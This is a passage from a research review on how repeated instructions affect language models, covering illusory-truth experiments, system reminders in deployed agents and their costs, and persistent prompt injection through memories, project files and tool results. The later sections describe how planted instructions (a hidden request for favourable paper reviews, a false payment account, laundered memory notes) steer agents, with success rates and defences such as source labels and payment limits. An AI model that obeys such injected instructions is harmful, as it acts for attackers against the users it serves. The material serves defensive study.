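In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) knew of no other direct test of the effect in language models. They reused Griffin and colleagues' 100 statements to test four small models in a simulated social network. Each model read five news feeds of four posts each, and could comment on, share or ignore each post. One post appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated claim and three new ones from 1 to 7.

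The researchers collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated claims than new ones, on average.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

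Repetition had no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano's ratings of truth and importance. The model rated repeated claims as less interesting, which is reasonable when a post has appeared five times. Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated claims as very slightly truer but lower on every other measure.

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma showed an illusory truth effect, because truth rose more than any other rating, and that Qwen showed a mere exposure effect, because all its ratings rose and importance rose most. This distinction is less secure than it sounds. A separate analysis estimated the gains for a statement in the middle of the scale, and Gemma's were nearly equal for truth (0.87) and importance (0.88) with the model's usual amount of randomness. Gemma also rated repeated claims as noticeably more cheerful, which the people in Griffin and colleagues' experiment did not. So none of the four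 models reproduced the human pattern closely.

Another possible explanation for the large rise in Qwen's importance ratings is that the model treated repetition as emphasis, as Qwen models did in Samanta and colleagues' storytelling test. The LLaMA models in that test did not, and in the present study repetition lowered Llama's importance ratings. The two studies' tasks were very different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives operators reason to expect a repeated rule to affect the two model families differently.

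The number of ratings makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers ran every simulation three times and got nearly identical answers, and all the ratings concern the same 100 statements. The selection of other posts in the feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, while repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together accounted for 6.4%.

The design also can't isolate the effect of each extra copy, because it compares claims that appeared five times with claims that hadn't appeared before. One earlier appearance might have had the same effect. The model's own comments also stayed in the context. If it had praised a post or shared it five times, a high truth rating could reflect consistency with those actions. Supplying fixed replies would rule this out.

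### Similar behaviour from different causes

People and models can share a bias on average but reach it in different ways. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) showed this in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, using a task unrelated to repeated messages. In the task, 110 people and two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between two options 100 times and saw the results after each choice.

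In one version, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky option gave 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise lost 10, so it lost points on average. People chose the risky option 71% of the time and the models between 74% and 90%, which suggests that both gave the rare loss too little weight. But the models mostly avoided the risky option right after a loss and returned to it one turn later, while people were least cautious three turns after the loss and then gradually became more cautious again. Across all the versions, a rule of choosing whichever option had scored higher on the previous turn matched 67% of people's choices and 78% to 91% of the models', depending on the model and how it received its history.

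A repeated instruction could produce the same kind of misleading resemblance between people and models. Both might follow it equally often, but a person may be responding to its familiarity after hearing it many times, and a model only to the latest copy. Comparing compliance rates would not reveal this difference.

The comparison between people and models holds best for the narrow claim that copies can influence a judgement even when they add no information. Both the students with the duplicated email and the open models that received duplicated tables showed this. The comparison holds less well for the size of the effect, which was modest in people and ranged from nothing to a full point on a seven-point scale in Bouleimen and colleagues' four models.

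The comparison between people and models fails most clearly once the earlier copies of a message are gone. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, analysed ratings from 567 people and found that repeated statements still seemed truer than new ones a month after the first reading. Removing the text therefore doesn't undo its effect on people. When a reminder is deleted from a model's context, all that remains of it is its influence on the replies the model wrote while it was there.

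## Repeated instructions in deployed systems and in system-prompt design

Companies that build chatbots and agents already repeat instructions to their models, and some have published how they do it. Most of these publications are engineers' reports describing what developers chose and noticed. Few of the reports include compliance figures, and none compares different numbers of copies of an instruction while keeping everything else the same.

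### Reminders that respond to events

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that the system prompt's instructions consistently lost influence in OpenDev sessions of more than 15 tool calls. OpenDev's developers decided against restating the whole prompt every few turns because most of it would be irrelevant at any given moment. Instead, the software checks for eight situations after each step, such as five file reads in a row, a failed command that the agent hasn't retried, or an attempt to finish with items left on the to-do list. When it finds one, it adds a short message just before the agent's next reply.

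The developers report that these reminders fixed each of the failures they had seen, but the reminders also contain new information, so this doesn't show that repetition fixed them. The reminder about an unfinished to-do list names the items still on it, so an agent that goes back to work may be responding to the list rather than to the repeated instruction to "finish all tasks". Similarly, the developers replaced a general "try again" message with six specific ones, such as one telling the agent to reread a file because it has changed. They say recovery from errors improved substantially, but give no rates.

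Some of OpenDev's early reminders fired at every step, and the agent got stuck in a loop responding to them. The software now limits how often each can appear, showing the reminder about unfinished tasks at most twice and those about errors at most three times before accepting the agent's decision. The loop doesn't prove that repetition gave the reminders more weight. If an agent replies to a reminder without doing the work, the tasks stay unfinished and the software sends the reminder again. This would happen even if the model ignored every copy except the latest.

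The developers also give no figures to support their preference for user-role reminders. They say a model treats a user message as something that has just happened and needs a response, while another system message blends in with the existing ones. But the same paper describes error-recovery guidance that OpenDev inserts as a system message, so even this product doesn't always use the user role.

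### Reminders in Claude and other agents

Anthropic publishes a version of the system prompt for its Claude apps. The November version for one model, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), lists six reminders and warnings that the company may send when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flags something or another condition is met. The reminder for long conversations goes at the end of the person's message and is meant to help Claude keep to its instructions. Under the prompt, Claude should follow this reminder when it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, other chats, including those with web search turned on, use unpublished versions.

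Anthropic uses the term "system reminder" more broadly in the glossary for Claude Code, its coding agent. There, the term covers any message the software adds to give Claude context, including the first copy of a project's instructions. Claude Code loads those instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session and reads the file again after compaction, when it replaces a long conversation with a summary. A log with many system reminders therefore doesn't necessarily contain many copies of one rule.

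The phrase "with every request" can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *Output styles* uses it for instructions that set the tone and format of Claude's replies. But Claude Code sends the whole context with every request, so the phrase is accurate even if the context contains only one copy of the instructions.

Users can still set up real repetition through hooks, actions that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* suggests a hook that appends a team's current priorities to every request. Some hooks belong to a skill, a set of instructions for a particular job. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, these keep running for the rest of the session unless their author marks them to run once. If a user invokes a skill for one task, its hooks could therefore keep adding reminders during unrelated work.

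Pydantic, which makes a framework for building agents, offers reminders as a ready-made feature. An example in its *System reminders* inserts "Stay focused on the original request" every fifth time the software calls the model, regardless of how many messages the user sends. An agent that needs 20 calls to finish one task would therefore get four reminders before the user typed anything else. Developers can also limit the number of reminders or make them depend on a condition.

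Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* repeats instructions more sparingly. Its example lets a user switch on a mode in which the agent divides large tasks among several smaller agents. A 58-word system message announces the mode, and a 14-word refresher follows every ten user turns, pointing to the full instructions in a tool's description. By turn 50, the context holds the announcement and four refreshers. When the user switches the mode off, the software adds a notice that the mode is off. The old messages stay in the context, so the design depends on the model following the latest one.

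These products usually put reminders near the end of the context, partly because it saves money. Providers can reuse the processing they have already done for the start of a request, but a change near the start prevents this. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) recommends putting updated information in the next user message or tool result for this reason, and Pydantic gives the same reason for keeping reminders out of the system prompt. The placement of these reminders is therefore weak evidence that models follow late instructions more often.

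### Advice on adding instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic generally advise writing less. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends starting with the smallest prompt that works and not carrying over every instruction written for older models. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) advises keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because lines that don't apply to the current task make Claude follow the relevant ones less closely. It also warns that Claude generally follows instructions added to the system prompt less strictly as their number grows, especially if any contradict each other.

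This advice is about adding different instructions, and neither company gives measurements for it. An extra copy also takes up space but introduces no new demand, and in Lavrenko's experiment a second copy could improve adherence. So the warnings about long prompts are a good reason to remove unnecessary rules, but they don't settle whether to repeat a necessary one.

Claims about roles can also go out of date quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic said that output styles carried more weight than its other ways of giving instructions, except additions to the system prompt, because they were in the system prompt. According to the current glossary, Claude Code delivers them in the conversation as system reminders, either inside a user message or as a separate system message, depending on the model. If an output style works differently after an update but its wording hasn't changed, its new role and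 position may be the cause.

### Side effects of reminders

Putting a reminder inside a user's message makes it harder for the model to tell who wrote what. According to the Claude prompt, users can add text in tags at the end of their own messages and claim that it comes from Anthropic, so Claude should be cautious about such text, especially if it encourages Claude to act against its values. A model can also mistake the software's reminder for the user's own words. For example, if the software adds a rule about price to a customer's message about durability, a shopping agent might reply, "As you asked, I chose the cheapest." If the interface hides the reminder, the customer couldn't tell where the idea came from.

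Developers use labels to reduce this confusion. Pydantic wraps reminders in a tag by default so that the model treats them as separate from the user's text, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends separate tags for each type of content. GitHub's *User prompt submitted* advises developers whose software changes a user's prompt to add context instead of rewriting it, and to consider telling the user about significant changes. Labels can't fully solve the problem, since a user or an attacker can copy them.

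Safety training can make a model ignore a genuine message. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist orders hidden in tool results, and warns that they may treat a system message placed right after a tool result as untrusted text. In that case, an instruction's recent position could reduce its influence. Anthropic describes this as known behaviour but doesn't say how often it happens. For these models, it recommends using the user message for anything the user types while the agent is working, and a separate system message for the software's own notices.

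According to the same guidance, Claude resists instructions that seem to work against the user, even when they come in the system role. Telling it to "ignore what the user said" is less effective than stating what has changed. Repeating a price rule after a customer asks for durability might therefore have less effect on Claude than on a model without this training.

Some models talk about an instruction or copy its wording when they should only follow it. This happened in Samanta and colleagues' storytelling test and in Xiang's experiments with extra attention.

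A rule can also affect work it wasn't meant for. OpenDev's agent sometimes reasons before acting, in a separate step where it has no tools. Its developers leave most instructions about tools out of that step's prompt to avoid pushing the model to act too soon. They don't report testing this choice, but it suggests a risk in repeating a reminder every turn, since many turns will have nothing to do with the rule.

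Changes of tone in long chats are harder to trace to a reminder. Suppose Claude became more formal after 40 turns. The long-conversation reminder could be responsible, but so could the length of the chat or its subject, and the subject might also have triggered another reminder. Comparing long chats with short ones wouldn't separate these causes, because the reminder is meant for long chats. Anthropic could test this by withholding the reminder from a random sample of long conversations, but users can't run that experiment.

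### Choosing how to repeat an instruction

If a model follows a rule as well at turn 50 as at turn 1, a reminder can't correct any drift and can only add cost or excess weight. Operators should therefore measure drift in their own application before adding reminders. The *SEQUOR* conversations suggest that many models need help over 50 turns, but reminders are usually unnecessary in short conversations. Repeating a ban may not help small models at all, as Robinette and colleagues found with Gemma 7B.

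When a reminder is necessary, a short one that refers to the original instruction saves space. In the persona experiments, a two-sentence reminder achieved more than half the benefit of restating the full description. But a short reminder only works if the original is still in the context. In Claude Code, for example, instructions given only in conversation may not survive compaction, so the software should restate them in full afterwards. A correction that describes the model's latest mistake may work better than either a short reminder or a full restatement, if the software can identify the mistake reliably.

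When to repeat an instruction depends on whether the software can recognise the decision it applies to. The shopping agent needs its price rule when it compares kettles, not when a customer asks about delivery, so a reminder just before the comparison avoids many unnecessary copies. Similarly, Claude Code loads some rules only when the agent works on certain files. A rule about tone or character applies to every reply, so a fixed schedule is simpler. In the persona experiments, waiting for drift had no overall advantage.

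Temporary reminders are the better default when a new one arrives every turn. They take up less context and are easier to withdraw, and no experiment has shown that keeping the old copies improves compliance. Persistent reminders make more sense when reminders are far apart, because the model would otherwise go many turns without one. A lasting change, such as a new rule for the rest of the session, should also stay in the context.

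Deleting old reminders by hand changes earlier messages, which on recent Claude models invalidates the saved reasoning in every later reply and the stored processing that makes requests cheaper. Anthropic's turn-scoped messages avoid this because the software never has to change the history it sends.

The role that gets the best compliance differs between models, but developers also have to consider how much authority each role carries. Anthropic tells developers to use the system role for rules that should hold even if the user objects, because Claude treats a user message as coming from the user. An operator who moves a rule to the user role might gain compliance in ordinary cases and lose it when a customer asks for an exception. That would be acceptable for a default such as "prefer the cheapest option", but not for a rule against revealing other customers' addresses.

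Better wording can reduce the need for these trade-offs. The instruction "Among products that meet the customer's stated needs, prefer the cheapest" puts those needs ahead of price, so repeating it is less likely to make the agent sell someone a bad kettle. The operator could add that the software inserts the message automatically, which might stop the model from treating each copy as a new decision.

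Operators should enforce some rules outside the model. Anthropic warns that Claude can break a written rule in a long session or because of an injected instruction, and recommends hooks or permissions for anything that must never happen. If the shopping agent must not spend more than $100, the payment software should reject larger orders. Fifty reminders might make violations rarer, but the software's limit would still apply when the model didn't follow them.

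### The cost of repetition

Suppose a 150-token reminder appears once per turn for 50 turns, and the software calls the model once each turn. Persistent reminders add 7,500 tokens to the final context. The model also processes the old copies again on each request, so the total is:

150 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 191,250 tokens

With temporary reminders, each request includes only one copy, for a total of 7,500 tokens.

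Caching reduces the difference. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that a provider can reuse its earlier processing if a new request starts with exactly the same text as a recent one. OpenDev's developers put the saving on reused tokens at about 88%. Storing text for reuse costs 1.25 times the normal price, or twice the normal price if the provider keeps it for an hour, according to Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*.

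With the cheaper kind of storage, the persistent reminders cost as much as this many tokens at the normal price:

7,500 × 1.25 + 183,750 × 0.12 = 31,425

The table compares three designs. The third gives the rule in full once and adds a 20-token refresher at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41, as in Anthropic's orchestration example. The figures exclude any copy of the rule in the system prompt.

| Design | Reminder tokens in the context at turn 50 | Total processed over 50 turns | Cost with caching, in normal-price tokens |
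|---|---|---|---|
| Full reminder every turn, persistent | 7,500 | 191,250 | about 31,400 |
| Full reminder every turn, temporary | 150 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Full text once, then four short refreshers, persistent | 230 | 9,500 | about 1,400 |

The third design is the cheapest with caching because it adds so little text, even though its messages stay in the context. It may not work as well, since up to nine turns pass without a new reminder.

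Rewriting the system prompt can cost more than any of these. If each turn adds 1,000 ordinary tokens, a one-word change to the system prompt at turn 50 makes the provider process about 50,000 tokens again. Storing them costs as much as 62,500 tokens at the normal price, roughly twice as much as all 50 persistent reminders.

Tool use multiplies these figures. With ten model requests per turn and one persistent reminder per turn, the model would process about 1.9 million reminder tokens before caching. A temporary reminder on every request would reduce that to 75,000.

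### A test for developers

A developer can test how the number of reminders and the position of the latest one each affect the model by varying them separately, using the same fixed replies and neutral filler text as the earlier design for isolating the number of reminders. For the shopping agent, the test could use 50-turn conversations with the rule in the system prompt. The latest reminder would appear at turn 30 or turn 50, and any earlier ones would appear in the first 29 turns. The table shows the total number of reminders in each of the six conditions.

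| Position of the latest reminder | No earlier reminders | 9 earlier reminders | 29 earlier reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 30 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Turn 50 | 1 | 10 | 30 |

Comparing results across a row shows the effect of extra copies, and comparing them down a column shows the effect of recency. An added condition with no reminders measures drift, and another that asks for the decision at turn 1 shows how much weight the rule has when it is fresh.

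The final request should come in several kinds, including some where the rule should give way.

| Final situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Two equally good kettles have different prices | Buy the cheaper one |
| The customer wants a kettle that will last, and the cheaper one has bad reviews | Buy the better one |
| The customer asks how to remove limescale | Answer without bringing up price |
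| The operator has just withdrawn the rule | Stop favouring the cheapest kettle |

A program can check which kettle the agent bought. People who don't know which condition a reply came from should rate whether it was helpful and natural, and whether it mentioned the reminder or attributed the rule to the customer. Refusals and unnecessary questions should be counted separately.

Adding new scenarios reduces uncertainty more than rerunning the same ones, because a model's answers to one scenario tend to be alike. Running 400 scenarios ten times each therefore gives less information than running 4,000 different scenarios once. With 400 scenarios of one kind in each condition, chance alone could move the difference between two rates near 50% by about seven percentage points. Using the same scenarios in every condition usually reduces that uncertainty.

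The second situation in the table is the main test of outsized weight, which would produce more bad kettles with 30 reminders than at turn 1. If the error rate rises with the number of earlier copies, temporary reminders should help. If the rate is higher only when the latest reminder is at turn 50, removing older copies would make little difference, and the operator should instead move the reminder, reword it or send it less often.

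The developer should then rerun the best designs with the agent writing its own replies, since its record of cheap purchases could still influence what it does at turn 50, after the temporary reminders are gone.

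## Injected instructions that persist across turns

Operators use reminders to repeat a rule to a model every turn, and outsiders can sometimes do the same. For example, the shopping agent might open a product page that contains an instruction to favour one seller. The instruction can affect only the current purchase if the page's text leaves the context afterwards, but it can affect purchases weeks later if the agent saves a note about it.

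### How outside text comes back

Many agents have a memory, a store of notes that their software loads into later conversations. According to *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent may record an instruction from a web page as a standing rule or a user preference, then keep following it in new conversations that no longer contain the page. In an example from *MemoryDojo* (2026), the software always loads a block of core memories, so an instruction that entered memory in the first session was still at the top of the memory loaded before the twentieth. Other software loads only the notes that seem relevant, but loading a harmless note can also load a planted one if the software has linked the two.

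Coding agents also load instructions from project files such as CLAUDE.md, so anyone who can edit the file can instruct the agent. These files have a large effect. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), agents added a particular comment to none of 524 functions without the file and to 67.7% of functions with it, although compliance weakened within a session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real project files against the code that agents later wrote, and found 59.8% compliance on average. Both studies used legitimate instructions, so their figures show the file's influence but don't measure how often an attack through it would work.

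A tool result is the simplest route, because it normally stays in the conversation history for every later reply.

As with reminders, text that is present at every turn may still be a single copy. A web page that the agent opened at turn 3 is one copy at turn 50, and a memory that the software loads once per session is one copy in each session. Copies accumulate only if the agent opens the page again, saves several notes about it, or uses software that adds the memory to each new message and keeps the earlier copies.

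### More chances, recency and copy count

Persistent text could gain influence by being present for more decisions, by appearing close to each reply, or by appearing in several copies.

The advantage of more chances needs no extra weight at all. If an injected instruction has probability p of changing any one decision, and the decisions are independent, its chance of changing at least one of n decisions is:

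1 − (1 − p)^n

If an injected instruction has a 2% chance of succeeding at each decision, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent decisions. Real decisions resemble one another, so the true figure would usually be lower, but the instruction can still succeed eventually without becoming more persuasive. *AdMem* (2026) makes the same point about the attacker's effort, since an attacker who gets text into memory once can benefit every time the software retrieves it.

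In the tests of agents' actions in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), software retrieved planted memories 94–98% of the time when the new task was close to the attacker's goal, but only 13–18% when it was distant. Once retrieved for a closely related task, the memories affected 60–89% of the agents' actions, depending on the model. A planted memory can therefore have no effect for many sessions and still influence the agent when a closely related task comes up.

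The evidence on recency comes mainly from single documents. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, hid instructions in long papers, résumés, emails and code changes, and found that the instructions worked better in the middle or at the end than at the front. WhoWins found a similar preference for later messages in many open models. But text that persists across turns isn't always recent. A page the agent has just reopened is close to the reply, while a memory in the system prompt may be thousands of tokens away.

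The closest test of how the number of copies of an instruction affects a model is a small experiment by Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. They asked Gemini-3-Flash to review papers containing a hidden request for a favourable review, and counted how often the request raised the scores of papers that had originally scored below 8 out of 10.

| Copies of the hidden request | Papers whose score rose |
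|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 5 | 51.9% |
| 7 | 48.0% |
| 9 | 50.6% |

Extra copies of the instruction didn't raise more scores. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 79 papers in most conditions, so the apparent decline after one copy could be chance. Location mattered far more than number. A single copy raised 58.2% of scores when placed in the middle of the paper and 91.1% when placed at the bottom. Li and colleagues don't report where they put the extra copies, so position may have changed along with number. They also tested only one model on one task, with no conversation.

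The evidence suggests that repeating an injected instruction across turns helps it by giving the model more chances to follow it and, in some settings, by making the latest copy more recent. It doesn't show that the number of copies itself gives the instruction more weight. No published study appears to have varied the number of identical injected copies across an agent's turns while keeping the latest copy in the same place.

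### Saved preferences that spread to other decisions

A saved preference can have outsized weight even when nobody is attacking the agent. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models facts about a user's private life and then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent must merge a large product catalogue. The agent should choose a "comprehensive" check of the data, but the memory might lead it to choose a "quick" one.

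The 105 scenarios covered five tendencies, including impatience and always picking the cheapest option. For each scenario, the researchers gave the model either five or six memories that expressed the tendency or neutral memories of similar length and detail. They counted how many important settings were worse than those the model chose with no memories. The neutral memories degraded 5–12% of these settings, depending on the model, and the biased ones degraded 38–83%.

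These figures describe a worst case. The researchers had a model rewrite each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, and some memories shared words with the settings they affected. When they moved each set of memories to a different scenario with no words in common, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4, so shared wording explains only part of the effect.

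In Llama-3.3-70B, the memories shifted the model's internal numbers in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or frugal. When the researchers reversed this shift, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. A stated preference can therefore act much like an order. A shopping agent that has saved "the customer likes bargains" might choose the cheapest delivery insurance for an expensive gift without being told to.

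Another test kept the number of memories constant and varied how many expressed impatience. When none did, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each degraded 7% of settings. Gemini degraded 88% when a quarter of the memories expressed impatience and 89% when all of them did, while GPT-5.4's rate rose gradually to 31%. The memories were different anecdotes, not copies, so each gave some new evidence about the user. GPT-5.4 had degraded 48% of settings in the main test of the same 21 scenarios, so its exact figures depend on the particular memories.

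### Whether the text looks trustworthy

Repetition may matter less than who appears to be speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to estimate a text's role from a model's internal activations. They put the same passages in every role, so the classifiers could learn only from the role markers. When they marked real user messages as tool results in four open models, the classifiers still assigned a 76–88% probability that the text was the user's.

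This measure also predicted whether an agent would obey an injected command. The researchers embedded one fixed command in web pages and varied only the text introducing it across 1,000 attempts. The command succeeded in 2% of the attempts in which it scored lowest as user text and 70% of those in which it scored highest. *LongPIBench* supports this with behavioural evidence, since requests that claimed to come from someone in authority worked better than other wordings.

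The classifiers also registered text less strongly as a system message the later it appeared in the context, and adding system markers made no difference. But on both gpt-oss models in WhoWins, a late developer message won more conflicts than the same text in a labelled user message. An operator's late reminder therefore kept some authority on those models, and the classifiers probably miss some of what a role does.

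Ye and colleagues didn't vary the number of copies, so their results don't show whether repetition has an effect when the apparent source is held fixed. An experimenter could test this by measuring compliance and apparent role with one copy and with several. If compliance rose with more copies while the measured role stayed the same, repetition would have an effect of its own.

Injected instructions can be harder to detect once an agent saves them to memory, because saving text often changes its wording. An agent may rewrite an instruction from a web page as "the customer prefers this seller", which no longer resembles outside text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of filters that search for the wording of an attack. The software may then put the note in the system prompt. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) points out that this bypasses defences designed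 for tool results and gives the note a role that models are trained to trust.

### Why repeating the operator's rule is a weak defence

An operator might respond by restating the original task after every piece of untrusted text, a technique known as the sandwich defence. In *LongPIBench*, it lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B only from 94–100% to 92–100% across four tasks, even though the restated task came after the hidden instruction and so had the benefit of recency. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and the defence may work better on stronger ones.

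In an agent, the operator may lose even the benefit of recency. If a reminder arrives at the start of a turn and the agent then opens five web pages, all five are more recent than the reminder, so a model that gives more weight to later text would give that weight to the pages.

A reminder also leaves the injected instruction in place for the next decision. Suppose reminders reduce the instruction's chance of success at each decision from 4% to 2%. Over fifty independent decisions, the chance of at least one success falls only from 87% to 64%. A general reminder to ignore instructions from web pages may not help with a saved note that looks like the customer's own preference.

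### Recording where each memory came from

Software can instead record the source of every memory when the agent saves it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this in a simulated office where six models paid invoices and sent reports over 60 sessions. Each model encountered 150 planted items in outside documents, such as a false payment account. In one condition, the memories had no source labels. In another, the model could see whether each memory came from the user or from outside. In the last, the software also prevented an outside memory from triggering an action until the user confirmed that memory.

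| Model | No defence | Visible labels | Enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The figures show how many planted items caused a wrong action at any later point. Much of the difference between undefended models arose when they read the documents, since Llama saved every planted item and Claude Haiku saved 6%. Items that a model saved usually caused a wrong action eventually.

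Visible labels worked when the model could see both a trusted and an untrusted memory. In all 990 cases where it used one of them, it used the trusted one. The labels failed when the only available memory was untrusted, and Llama used that memory almost every time. The main argument for enforcement is that a developer can't be sure in advance how a new model will behave.

Enforcement interrupts some legitimate work, because suppliers do send new account details by email. With no attacker present, the models completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89–100% when undefended. Each genuine outside fact required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it, and the software then stored the answer as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts, not the number of requests.

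Motwani's planted texts didn't change in response to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. The results would probably be worse with a determined attacker and a busy customer.

### Removing duplicates and old memories

If extra copies do carry weight, software can remove that advantage by keeping only one copy. It should compare sources as well as wording, because an agent may write three different notes about the same page. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, telling the model to discount copies often had little effect. Schuster and colleagues trained models to resist repetition, but nobody has tested that training on injected instructions.

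Merging duplicate memories can cause problems when their sources aren't equally trusted. Motwani's software combined memories on the same topic every five sessions. When it mixed the user's statements with outside notes, it labeled the result untrusted, so cautious models asked the user for the same detail again. Claude Sonnet and Gemini completed 75% and 70% of requests unprompted without a rule against such mixing, compared with 86% with the rule. Software should therefore merge duplicates only when they have the same level of trust, and keep a record of every source.

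Removing duplicates does not protect against a single planted note, and it is not safe to rely on other memories to crowd the note out. In *MemPoison* (2026), planted memories still corrupted about 39–44% of cases when the store held 500 records.

Making memories expire gives an injected instruction fewer chances to succeed. In the earlier example, an instruction with a 2% chance of succeeding at each decision has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty decisions, but a 33% chance if it expires after twenty. Expiry also removes genuine facts. With Motwani's limit of 20 sessions, the enforced defence left between 1% and 7% of requests without a detail they needed, though some models had never saved it. Renewing a memory when the user confirms it is safer than renewing it whenever the agent uses it, since a planted note might otherwise be renewed each time the agent acts on it for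 the attacker.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a more selective approach that lets suspicious memories fade and strengthens harmless ones. This approach depends on how well the software tells the two apart. *AdMem* warns that when a model scores memories by reading text from the environment, an attacker who controls that text may be able to influence the scores.

Recording the source of each memory also makes malicious memories easier to remove. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end of each run, 67–93% of the memories saved from them remained in undefended agents, because those memories didn't include their source. None remained in agents that labeled memories with their source. Motwani didn't measure how many genuine memories were also removed.

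### Roles and training

Developers should avoid loading outside text into the system prompt, which gives it the authority of a system instruction. They can deliver memories as tool results with their sources attached, or have software extract only the facts the task needs. The shopping agent could store a kettle's price and rating but not the seller's text. Changing the role alone may not be enough, since Ye and colleagues found that text could still appear to a model to come from the same source after its role markers changed.

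Training on the instruction hierarchy should make models give more weight to a message's role. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether such training teaches models to distinguish roles or only to recognise familiar triggers. In *LongPIBench*, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to resist injections let almost none succeed on three benchmarks with short inputs, but 78% succeeded on the paper's long documents. A larger version might do better. *LongPIBench* suggests that the added text may dilute the defence or that the position of the instructions may matter, but its tests can't separate the two. Either effect would be a problem for an agent at turn 50.

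### Limiting what the agent may do

Some injected text will probably get through, so the remaining protection is to limit the harm it can do. The agent could be allowed to read any product page but pay only through approved shops, and it could need the customer's approval to change a delivery address. These limits hold whether an instruction appears once or fifty times.

Defences against persistent injected instructions have to cover every route to the same action or text. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), only one of six defences consistently disrupted memory attacks. It removed the tool that recalls memories, but even that failed when models could search the original documents.

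Developers should also save confirmation requests for actions such as paying a new account, because people who see the same request all day may stop reading it. In Motwani's test, attacks on Llama succeeded 5% of the time when the user approved one bad request in ten, and 15% of the time when the user approved half. A request to pay a new account should show the customer where the account number came from.
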